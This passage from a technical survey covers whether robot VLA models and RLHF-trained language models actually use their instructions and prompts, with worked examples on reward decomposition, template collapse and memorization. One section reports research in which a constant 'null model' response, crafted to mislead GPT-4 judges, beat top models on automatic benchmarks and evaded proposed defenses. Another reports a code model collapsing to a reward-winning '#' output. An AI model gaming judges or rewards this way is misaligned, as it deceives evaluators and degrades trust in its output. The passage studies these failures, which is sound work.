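| Instruction | pi0 | pi0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Same words in random order | 89.4% | 95.2% |
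| "Do something" | 26.3% | 46.9% |
| Blank | 25.2% | 50.1% |

Both models relied heavily on the instruction but hardly on its word order. Without useful instructions, they could still complete many tasks, presumably because the scene often suggests what to do. This may explain why random letters made little difference in the salad-dressing task. Fei and colleagues found that a blank instruction barely affected OpenVLA-OFT's performance on one group of LIBERO tasks but greatly reduced it on the group with the longest tasks.

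Zhan and colleagues also rewrote instructions without changing their meaning. One rewrite called a wine bottle a "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks". With descriptions like this, pi0 succeeded only 7.4% of the time and pi0.5 30.4%. A model that ignored the text would have succeeded as often as before, so these models were using the text but depended on familiar words.

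Zhan and colleagues' modified versions of pi0 and pi0.5 scored 64.9% and 70.6% when given the command "Do something". The researchers count this as greater robustness, but the command doesn't identify a task. A higher score means that the model is better at inferring the intended task from the scene, not at following instructions.

A better test changes the task but keeps the scene the same. Fei and colleagues changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success fell to nearly zero, and the models tended to reach for the original object.

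Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a similar failure on a real robot. They trained pi0.5 to rotate a carrot and to push a banana back 5 cm, with the objects in varying positions. It performed both tasks almost perfectly but failed when told to rotate the banana. The model had learned to find the objects in different positions, but not to separate each action from the object it was always paired with. This resembles policy confounding, except that the misleading link came from the demonstrations rather than from the agent's own habits.

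### Rearranging the demonstrations

Singh and Kanjilal argue that VLAs fail on LIBERO-PRO because the demonstrations vary too little. LIBERO provides 50 human demonstrations of each task, all with almost the same layout. Their model, RageVLA, learns from rearranged versions of these demonstrations, a form of domain randomization.

They first divide each demonstration into phases, such as approaching an object, grasping it and putting it down. They then move the objects and adjust each phase so that the gripper moves in the same way relative to its object:

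new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose

A pose is a matrix that describes position and orientation. If the gripper originally came down from 10 cm above a bottle, it now comes down from 10 cm above the bottle's new position. Singh and Kanjilal play each new demonstration in the simulator and keep it only if it completes the task. They also move tasks to other rooms and tables and add 20 paraphrases of each instruction. This produced 132,610 training demonstrations.

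RageVLA also has a separate vision component that gives the action network a list of objects and their positions. The whole system has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for pi0.5.

RageVLA's average success rate on LIBERO-PRO was 72%, against 53% for pi0.5, the best previously published VLA. RageVLA succeeded 59% of the time when objects swapped places and 52% when the task changed. The fair comparison for changed tasks is pi0.5's 26% with the correct instruction. RageVLA did worse than pi0.5 when objects changed appearance (72% against 96%), and Singh and Kanjilal had not varied color or texture in training.

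The researchers also tested whether RageVLA uses the object positions it receives. In LIBERO's original layouts, they gave the action network the wrong position for each object but left the camera images unchanged. Success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A policy that had memorized its motions would still have done well in these familiar layouts, so the drop is strong evidence that RageVLA's movements depend on the positions.

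When the target moved 28 cm along one side of the table, RageVLA succeeded 86.5% of the time and pi0.5 succeeded 10.5% of the time. When it moved in the other direction, the success rates were 49.5% and 7%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training data from that of the vision component. All the results come from simulated LIBERO tasks.

Other experiments suggest that varied data can help without a special design. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that pi0.5 improved from 47.9% to 70.1% on altered tasks after further training on 80 demonstrations from other tasks. Most of the gain came from avoiding obstacles, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With an altered camera, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

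### Does reinforcement learning after imitation help?

A model trained by imitation mostly sees the situations that a competent demonstrator gets into. A small error can put the robot in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes a larger one. With reinforcement learning, the model can practice recovering from its own mistakes. But if the objects always start in the same places, the reward still does little to teach it to look for them.

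RIPT-VLA was tuned with reinforcement learning, but this alone did not make it more robust than OpenVLA-OFT. In Fei and colleagues' tests, RIPT-VLA scored 97.5% on LIBERO, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT. On LIBERO-Plus, it scored 68.4% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also found RIPT-VLA slightly less successful, whether the scene changed before or during an episode.

*VLA-RFT* (2025) reports modest gains from reinforcement learning after imitation. When objects or the robot arm started in different positions, the success rate rose by at most a little over six percentage points.

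Reinforcement learning seems to help more when the training scenes vary. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared it with further imitation for OpenVLA on a task of picking up an object and placing it in a container. Training used 16 tables, 16 objects and varying positions. The tests then introduced new conditions of three kinds:

| Kind of test | Examples | Result of reinforcement learning compared with imitation |
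|---|---|---|
| Execution | New starting positions, an object that moves during the task | Much better |
| Meaning | New objects, containers and wording | Moderately better |
| Vision | New tables, textures and image noise | About the same |

The execution tests are the most relevant, because a robot can't reliably grasp an object that moves during the task unless it responds to the movement. The gain in these tests suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's responses to object positions, even if it doesn't help the model handle unfamiliar images.

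Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, studied how the number and variety of training tasks affect the result. They compared three methods. The first trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The second trains a separate network, called a critic, to predict the future reward of each action. The model then proposes several actions, and the robot takes the one with the highest predicted reward. The third uses the critic to train the model itself.

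Reinforcement learning on a few tasks made the model worse at handling objects it hadn't trained on. With many varied tasks, both methods that used a critic improved performance on unseen tasks, and training the model with the critic worked best. Imitating successful attempts helped much less. Korniak and colleagues found that the training tasks also had to require different kinds of solutions. Better results on unseen objects suggest, but don't prove, that a model makes better use of its images, since a more forgiving grasp that works on many objects would also raise the score.

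## How training on human feedback resembles a deterministic game and how it differs

A language model's actions have more predictable effects than a robot's, because each word it outputs goes directly into the text. In this respect, training on human feedback is closer to a deterministic Atari game than to robotics.

### One update, step by step

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. RLHF begins with a starting model that can already answer prompts and a reward model trained on human comparisons. Most reward models follow the *Bradley–Terry* formula. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

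P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))})

A lead of two points, for example, predicts that people will prefer the first response 88% of the time. Each update then has five steps:

1. The training software draws a prompt x.
2. The language model generates a response. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, samples one and adds it to the text, until it samples the marker that ends the response.
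3. The reward model scores the complete response.
4. The software subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model.
5. It adjusts the language model to make the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely.

In practice, each update uses many prompts. PPO uses a critic to estimate the expected reward. A newer method, GRPO, drops the critic and evaluates each response relative to a group of responses (*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, 2025).

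If π is the current model and π₀ the starting model, the total reward after step 4 is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a response scores 2 and has become 20 times as likely as it was under the starting model. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3, which leaves a reward of 1.7.

### Text generation as a decision process

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this procedure as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the transitions are deterministic. Each episode starts with a prompt drawn from a distribution. The reward model's score comes only with the final token, although the software can apply the drift penalty at each token.

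*Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) use essentially the same description. *CPGD* (2025) also gives a simpler version in which the whole response is a single action, so a single-turn conversation has no transitions.

| | Atari without sticky actions | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | Deterministic | Deterministic |
| Start state | Always the same, or one of a few | One of many prompts |
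| Later observations | New screens | The model's own tokens |
| Choice of action | Often the best known action, with some exploration | Sampled from the model's probabilities |
| Policy before training | Usually a network with random weights | A model that already responds to prompts |
| Repetition | Many games from the same start | Usually few passes over the prompts |

The variety of prompts makes it harder to memorize a separate response to each one, especially in a few passes. A search like the Brute's would be hopeless, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of just ten tokens. RLHF can find good responses only because the starting model already gives them a reasonable probability.

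Sampling adds randomness, but unlike sticky actions, it never replaces the action the model chose, and the sampled token always becomes part of the model's input. The model may have to adapt to an unlikely token it has just produced, but it can do this without using the prompt.

Other kinds of reinforcement learning for language models change the source of the reward or add outside text:

| Training | Transitions | Reward | New information after the prompt |
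|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Deterministic | Reward model's score | None |
| Checkable answers | Deterministic | Result of a rule or program that checks the answer | None |
| Tools | Deterministic if the tool adds no randomness | Often the outcome of the task | The tool's output |

The condition for tools comes from *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024). Even a deterministic tool can return something the model couldn't have predicted, such as the contents of a file. In *ArCHer* (2024), which trains agents over several turns, the environment can also give a reward at the end of each turn.

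When answers can be checked, a model that gives every question the same answer can be right only as often as the most common answer occurs. If 60% of the questions in a training set have the answer "yes", always answering "yes" earns 60% of the available reward. If every question has a different answer, repeating one answer earns almost nothing.

### What an open-loop policy would be

In RLHF, the model generates all of the text except the prompt, so nothing after the prompt gives it new information about its task. As in other deterministic environments where only the start state is random, one observation at the start is enough.

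The equivalent of an open-loop policy is therefore one whose response does not depend on the prompt, so that π(y|x) is the same for every x. Such a policy can still vary its responses, for example by choosing at random among a thousand stock replies. In template collapse, a model's reasoning varies between samples but hardly depends on the input. But, as with action sequences in a deterministic game, some fixed response always does at least as well as a random mixture.

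A model that has memorized a good answer to each training prompt still has to recognize the prompt, so it is closed-loop, like the agents that memorized mazes.

The value of reading the prompt is the gap between the best average reward with and without it:

E_x[max_y r(x, y)] − max_y E_x[r(x, y)]

To see when this is small, divide the reward into three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + m(x, y)

Here a(x) depends only on the prompt, b(y) depends only on the response, and m(x, y) depends on how well they match. The a(x) term doesn't affect the choice of response, because it adds the same amount for every response to a prompt. If m is always zero, the response with the highest b is best for every prompt, and reading the prompt has no value. More generally, the value of reading the prompt can't exceed the difference between the largest and smallest values of m.

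### An example with two prompts and three responses

Suppose half the prompts ask for the capital of France and half ask how to boil an egg. The model can answer the first question, answer the second, or give a generic reply that thanks the user warmly and offers general advice. The reward model gives each specific answer 1 point for style and the generic reply 3 points. It adds w points if the response answers the question in the prompt.

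| Response | France prompt | Egg prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 + w | 1 | 1 + w/2 |
| Egg instructions | 1 | 1 + w | 1 + w/2 |
| Generic reply | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best policy depends on w:

| w | Best average with the prompt | Best average without it | Value of reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (generic reply) | 3 (generic reply) | 0 |
| 3 | 4 (right answer each time) | 3 (generic reply) | 1 |
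| 6 | 7 (right answer each time) | 4 (one specific answer to both) | 3 |

The generic reply scores highest when its two-point lead in style is greater than the reward for answering the question. It then works from any start state, like always pushing up in Freeway. This can happen even when the reward model takes the prompt into account. With w = 1, it scores "Paris" above egg instructions when the user asks about France, but scores the generic reply above both.

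### The starting model makes a difference

This example leaves out the drift penalty. With the penalty, the best policy has a known form, which Rafailov and colleagues use in their derivations:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) e^{r(x, y)/β}

Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, but it starts from the probabilities of the original model, π₀. Even if the reward depends only on the response, the best policy still depends on the prompt because π₀'s probabilities do.

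Suppose w = 1 and the starting model gives the right answer 90% of the time, the generic reply 9% and the wrong answer 1%. The best policy gives the generic reply about 21% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1. The right answer and the generic reply are equally likely when β is about 0.43. So when the reward favors a generic reply, a strong penalty can preserve the model's use of the prompt, but a weak one can't.

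The penalty also limits which fixed responses RLHF is likely to learn. If each token of a 20-token reply has a probability of one half under the starting model, the penalty for always giving that reply with β = 0.1 is 0.1 × 20 × log 2, or about 1.4 points. For a strange text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one in 100, the penalty would be about 92 points. RLHF is therefore much more likely to produce a short, bland reply than a long, strange one, even if the strange one scores higher before the penalty.

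### Constant responses that won benchmarks

The scores in the example were invented. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether real scorers would reward a constant response. They used three benchmarks in which a version of GPT-4 judged other models' responses. Their "null model" returned the same text to every instruction.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
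|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues designed the text to mislead the judge, without access to the benchmarks' instructions. They also tried constant responses that only gave reasons for a high rating, and these won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0. The judge therefore penalized ordinary text that didn't answer the question, and the successful responses worked by misleading it.

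The researchers tested two defenses. The first, keeping the judge's exact instructions private and publishing only reworded versions, didn't help. With a smaller judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a response developed on the reworded instructions won 92.1% of the time under the original ones. The second, a filter for improbable text, failed to catch a response that won 76.8% of comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge.

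Like the Brute's scores, these results show only what the scoring system permits. RLHF might not find such a response, and the drift penalty makes it less likely to. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may score such responses differently.

### Can a reward model learn without the prompt?

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain how a reward model could learn to neglect the prompt. Training on comparisons pushes the model to widen the gap between the scores it gives the preferred and rejected responses. Each pair of responses typically appears with only one prompt, so the model can often widen the gap using features of the responses alone, such as their length.

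One test used QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, and two datasets from its training. Each pair of responses was kept, but its prompt was replaced with others from the same dataset. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centered on their original values.

Mao and colleagues then divided each gap into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part is the amount they subtract from the gap so that, averaged over plausible prompts, the reward model predicts a 50% chance of each response being preferred. Suppose one response leads by 3 points under the original prompt and trails by 1 point under another, equally plausible one. The prompt-free gap is 1, because subtracting it leaves +2 and −2, which balance. The prompt-related gap under the original prompt is 2.

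However, a stable gap can be reasonable, because a person might still prefer the better-written response when both are off-topic under the new prompt. The gap also can't show whether the reward model lowered both scores because the responses were off-topic. If two responses score 6 and 4 under the right prompt and 2 and 0 under a wrong one, the gap stays at 2 even though both scores fall by 4.

### Removing the question and replacing it

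Mathematics provides a clearer test, because a solution to the wrong problem is wrong however well it is written. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had language models write several solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick the best. They then removed the question from the reward model's input or replaced it with a different one. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of problems:

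| Input to the reward model | Qwen-based reward model, best of 16 | Llama-based reward model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution and wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on consistency rather than on whether they follow from the question. The first column is weak evidence for this, since the reward model added only 2.1 points to begin with. In the second column, removing the question reduced the 10.4-point gain by 3 points and substituting a wrong question eliminated it, so the Llama-based model used the question when given one.

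A written solution also usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a reward model can often infer the problem from the solution. Changing the numbers in the question generally affected the scores more than removing the question did. A reward model that never saw the question could give a high score to a correct solution to an easier problem, but the effect of changing the numbers suggests that the tested models would often penalize such a solution.

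### Newer tests and proposed fixes

The strongest evidence that reward models use the prompt comes from *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026). *Poolwise* scored each response under its own prompt and four others chosen at random, and examined the scores themselves instead of the gaps between responses. Seven reward models gave a response its highest score under its own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average. Prompts with a different request on a related subject lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6.

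They also separated the effects of the prompt, the response and the match between them, much like a, b and m above. The match had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response alone. This is compatible with the stable gaps that Mao and colleagues found, because a penalty shared by both responses doesn't change the gap between them.

These penalties can depend on small details of the input. In four of the five main models that use a marker at the end of the text, removing it reduced the penalty for a wrong prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations. The tests used plainly off-topic responses that were written for other prompts. A generic reply can fit many prompts, so it may avoid most of the penalty.

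A reward model trained on comparisons can still learn to take the prompt into account. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on about 6,700 pairs of responses. With the Bradley–Terry method, a wrong prompt lowered the score by about 2.0 standard deviations. When they trained the same model to predict people's numerical ratings instead, the drop was about 2.8.

Other researchers have changed the training to make the prompt matter more. Mao and colleagues train first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and return the others to the pool for later. They report that the resulting reward models generalize better. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods that add training examples. RRM weakens the influence of irrelevant features, and CROME strengthens the influence of relevant ones.

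Lu and colleagues train a separate network, a decoder, to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response. If the reconstruction is poor, the response probably has little to do with the prompt. They use the reconstruction error in training the reward model, in effect subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. This would directly penalize a generic reply, because nobody could tell from it what the user had asked.

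The method raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 83.22% to 86.83%. RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt, so the gain doesn't measure how much the scores depend on the prompt. However, Lu and colleagues report that their model consistently preferred on-topic responses in a separate test. The decoder measures relevance rather than quality. It chose the original response over a version rewritten in a different style up to 87.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones.

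Relevance can also conflict with safety. A refusal to answer a harmful request may look off-topic next to a response that answers it, so Lu and colleagues switch off the adjustment when the preferred response has a much larger error than the rejected one.

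## Measuring whether trained language models respond to their input

Reward models usually score off-topic responses lower, but training can still produce a language model that ignores its prompts. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found a clear case while training models to complete Python code. They trained a reward model on labeled completions, then used its scores to train the code model. When they made the drift penalty very weak, the code model answered every prompt with "#", the character that begins a Python comment.

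They suspect that the reward model's training data caused this. Many of the completions were random lines from programs, labeled as good, and 40% to 50% of the lines in those programs were comments. The reward model may therefore have learned to score comments highly whatever the surrounding code. The labels were artificial, so this doesn't show how often real human feedback has the same effect.

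### Two kinds of variety

A few outputs are enough to spot a model that always writes "#", but template collapse is harder to see because the text keeps changing. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied it in *RAGEN-2*, using language models that learn to reason and act in puzzles, math problems and other tasks. The reward comes from the result of the task, not from a model of human preferences, so this isn't RLHF, although it uses some of the same algorithms and a similar drift penalty.

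Researchers often monitor this kind of training by measuring *entropy*, which is higher when the model's text is more varied. Let X be everything the model has received or written before it starts to reason, and let Z be the reasoning that follows. The total variety of the reasoning has two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z|X) is the variety among samples of reasoning for the same input. I(X;Z) is the mutual information between the input and the reasoning, or how much the reasoning reveals about the input. Suppose there are four equally likely prompts. The table compares three invented models, in bits:

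| Model | Total variety | Variety within a prompt | Dependence on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses among four stock texts at random, whatever the prompt | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Has one text for each prompt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Has two texts for each prompt and chooses between them at random | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The usual entropy measures track variety within a prompt. They would rate the first model highest, even though it ignores its prompts.

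### Tracing the reasoning back to its prompt

To estimate I(X;Z), Wang and colleagues test whether they can identify the prompt from the reasoning. They take a batch of prompts and the reasoning the model wrote for each, and use the same model to calculate how probable each piece of reasoning would be after every prompt in the batch. The test succeeds for a piece of reasoning if it is most probable after its own prompt. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, the success rate is no better than chance, which is 1/64 (about 1.6%) for a batch of 64.

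Here is an invented example with three prompts. The numbers are natural logarithms of probabilities, so those closer to zero are more probable.

| Reasoning written for | After prompt A | After prompt B | After prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | −20 | −26 | −25 |
| Prompt B | −27 | −21 | −24 |
| Prompt C | −23 | −22 | −22.5 |

The test succeeds for A and B but not for C, so the success rate is two thirds, compared with one third by chance.

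A second measure also accounts for the size of the differences. The reasoning for A is 2.97 times as probable after its own prompt as on average across the three prompts, close to the maximum of 3. For C, the ratio is 0.92. The average logarithm of this ratio estimates the mutual information between the prompt and the reasoning. It is 0.69 here, out of a possible 1.10, and would be zero if the reasoning did not depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues also adjust for the length of the reasoning and smooth the estimates over time.

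A model could get a high score with poor reasoning by copying a few words from the prompt, which would make the reasoning easy to trace. It could also get a low score without having an open-loop policy, because the test leaves out the actions. For example, it could write the same stock reasoning about every puzzle and still choose its move by looking at the puzzle. In Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, one model succeeded 97.9% of the time without any remedy for template collapse, which it could hardly have done without using the numbers in its prompt.

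### What happened during training

Most of the experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, for up to 400 rounds, typically with eight prompts per round and 16 attempts at each. Wang and colleagues found that the model's reasoning became less dependent on the input early in training, before task success declined, while still varying widely across attempts at the same prompt. Format checks didn't reveal the problem, because some runs with low input dependence had almost perfectly formatted outputs.

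Across runs with different training settings, the best measure of input dependence had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Input dependence is therefore the better warning sign, but 0.39 is only a moderate correlation. The runs also differed in how strictly they applied a remedy that tends to raise both input dependence and success, which could account for part of the correlation.

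### When every attempt earns the same reward

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which the model's attempts all earn about the same reward. In GRPO, an attempt's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the average for that prompt. If eight of 16 attempts succeed and earn 1 point, each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, and the rewards provide no information about how to change the model.

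More generally, if g(x) is the part of the update that comes from the rewards for prompt x, its size has an upper limit:

|g(x)| ≤ C √Var(R|x)

Here Var(R|x) is the variance of the rewards for prompt x, and C is a constant. The update also includes the drift penalty and a bonus for unpredictable choices. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the reward part of the update grew with the variance, while the part from the penalty and bonus stayed about the same size. They argue that when rewards vary little, the penalty and bonus dominate the update and push the reasoning toward text that suits any input.

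The argument is more convincing for the bonus than for the penalty, because a strong drift penalty can preserve the starting model's use of the prompt. The measurements show how large this part of the update is, but not whether it makes the reasoning less dependent on the prompt. Changing the strength of the penalty or the bonus mainly affected how much responses to the same prompt varied.

The evidence that reward variance matters is stronger. Wang and colleagues trained four models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In each round, they ranked the prompts by reward variance and trained each model on a different quarter.

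| Prompts used for training | Success | Input dependence | Variety within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Models trained on prompts with low reward variance depended less on their input and succeeded less often. But models also learn less about the task from these prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that weaker input dependence caused the lower success.

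In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid, input dependence fell steadily as the researchers made the agent's movements more random. In Atari, randomness defeated agents that replayed memorized actions, but in FrozenLake it also made the rewards noisier, which made good decisions harder to tell from lucky ones.

### Training only on informative prompts

The proposed remedy is to skip prompts with little reward variance. In each round, the software ranks the prompts by variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, such as 90%. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the first three make up 90% of the total, so the model trains only on those three. In one Sokoban experiment, the filter kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight.

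The table shows the highest success rate in training without and with the filter, for some of the models and algorithms tested:

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Math questions | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |

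Filtering improved the average score in all 11 combinations of model, algorithm and type of input, by between 0.8 and 35.8 percentage points. It lowered success in eight of the 40 individual comparisons, usually by less than a point. The largest single gain was on FrozenLake, where the success rate of a model that played from images rose from 19.5% to 79.0%. Filtering also made each training step 26% to 41% faster in a test on Sokoban, because fewer attempts were used in the update.

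The filter works best when some prompts have much higher reward variance than others. When the variances are all similar, it discards useful data, which may explain why it lowered success in FrozenLake with GRPO.

Better performance didn't always come with greater input dependence. In one Sokoban comparison, the filter raised success from 12.9% to 23.6% and the measure of input dependence from 0.83 to 1.80. Another method, which kept every prompt but used only the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards, raised success to 16.8% but lowered input dependence to 0.20.

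### Does RLHF memorize its training examples?

The study that produced the "#" model was mainly about whether RLHF makes a model reproduce its training data. Pappu and colleagues trained Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, using 6,554 Python examples written by another language model. They gave the trained model the beginning of an example and compared its most likely continuation with the original.

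An example counted as memorized if the model's continuation differed from the original by at most 10% of its length and a control model that had not trained on the example failed to match the original. The control rules out completions that any good code model would produce, such as a closing bracket. Very short completions and those that the model could mostly copy from the prompt were also excluded.

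Some examples contained invented file paths that included people's names, to represent private information. The table shows how often models reproduced ordinary examples and these file paths:

| How the model learned from the examples | Ordinary examples memorized | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
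| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

IPO trains a language model directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. The IPO tests used Google's Gemma models, so their results aren't exactly comparable to those in the first two rows.

Language models trained with RLHF memorized much less than those fine-tuned directly, probably because they never received the original completions, only scores for their own. They did receive the prompts, but memorized fewer than 0.5% of them even after 70 passes through the data. In tests with the larger Gemini Pro and with other datasets, prompt memorization stayed below 1%.

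RLHF didn't reliably remove what a model had memorized earlier. Of 319 ordinary examples memorized during fine-tuning, 43% to 47% remained memorized after reinforcement learning. The drift penalty had a larger effect on the file paths. The fine-tuned model reproduced them 54.8% of the time. After reinforcement learning, this rate was the same with a strong penalty but fell to 12.6% with a weak one.

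A low memorization rate is good for privacy, but it doesn't show that a model responds properly to its prompts. The "#" model ignored its prompts, yet it reproduced none of the longer completions that this test counts. A model that does complete a memorized example is still using its prompt.

### Learning the format of the prompt

A model can also depend on features of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, call one form of this *prompt overfitting*. They used PPO to train small language models in two text environments, one about navigating a grid and one about household tasks. Each prompt gave the goal, the possible actions, the agent's observations and what it was carrying.

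They wrote this information in four formats. Two used line breaks and differed in the order of the items, one used tags like those in a web page, and one was ordinary prose. After training on the first format only, models with 78 million and 780 million parameters succeeded in more than 90% of the household tasks in that format, compared with at most 45% before training. Success fell by about 30% with the prose format. It fell by a similar amount with the tagged format in the grid environment.

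Aissi and colleagues then compared the models' internal representations of the prompts on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. In the 78-million-parameter model, the average similarity was 0.99 between different situations in the same format, but only 0.38 between the same situation in two formats. These similarities were almost the same before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning didn't create the sensitivity to format. The model succeeded at most of its tasks, so the small differences within a format must have carried useful information.

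Training on all four formats, a kind of domain randomization for text, made performance more even but lowered the best scores. A second method trained the model to act using only the first format, but also adjusted it so that the same situation had similar representations in all four. On a fifth format that neither method had used in training, this second method did better:

| Model size | Trained on all four formats | Trained to match representations |
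|---|---|---|
| 78 million parameters | 77% | 92% |
| 780 million parameters | 80% | 86% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 66% | 76% |

### Relying on the easiest cue

If two features of the prompt predict the reward equally well, training gives the model no reason to prefer the intended one. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested which one a model learns to use. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue movie reviews. In one task, each review began with a rating out of 10. The model earned a high reward for a positive continuation if the rating was above 6, and for a negative one otherwise. The word "review" also appeared before the high ratings, so the model could respond to that word and ignore the number.

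Cruz and colleagues repeated this with other pairs of features and measured how easily a simple classifier could detect each feature in GPT-2's internal representations. The trained model was more likely to rely on the misleading feature when the right one was hard to detect by comparison. They could correct this by adding training examples that contained the misleading feature without the right one. The features that were easiest to detect needed no such examples. These examples had to make up 5% of the training data for the rating task and 50% for a task based on counting spaces.

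In the space-counting task, adding many of these examples seemed to teach the model to write a negative continuation for every prompt. When they make up 50% of the examples, only a quarter of all examples contain the right feature, so a negative continuation is correct 75% of the time. This learned response doesn't use the information the model needs, and it resulted from an attempt to stop the model from using the wrong cue.

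Earlier research had found the same preference for easily detected features in supervised training, so it is not specific to reinforcement learning. Because the experiments used small GPT-2 models and one misleading feature at a time, they don't show how strong the effect is in larger models.

### Performance on new inputs after RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, testing models based on LLaMA 7B on summarizing text and following instructions. The summarization models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-4 judged the RLHF models' responses to be better on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input, and their advantage grew as the test inputs became less like the training data. This is evidence against the idea that RLHF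 generally teaches models to ignore their prompts, since that should make them worse at handling new ones.

RLHF also made the responses less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 500 inputs. The responses to a single input were much more alike after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. Responses to different inputs, compared using one response per input, were also more alike on some measures. Kirk and colleagues conclude that RLHF models tend to write more similar text regardless of the input.

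This doesn't show that the responses depend less on the input, because variety across inputs corresponds to H(Z), which falls if either I(X;Z) or H(Z|X) falls. In the example with four prompts, switching from two texts per prompt to one reduces the total variety from 3 bits to 2, while dependence on the prompt stays at 2 bits. RLHF might similarly have reduced the variety of responses to each input, or it might have taught the model a uniform style that makes accurate summaries of different articles sound alike.

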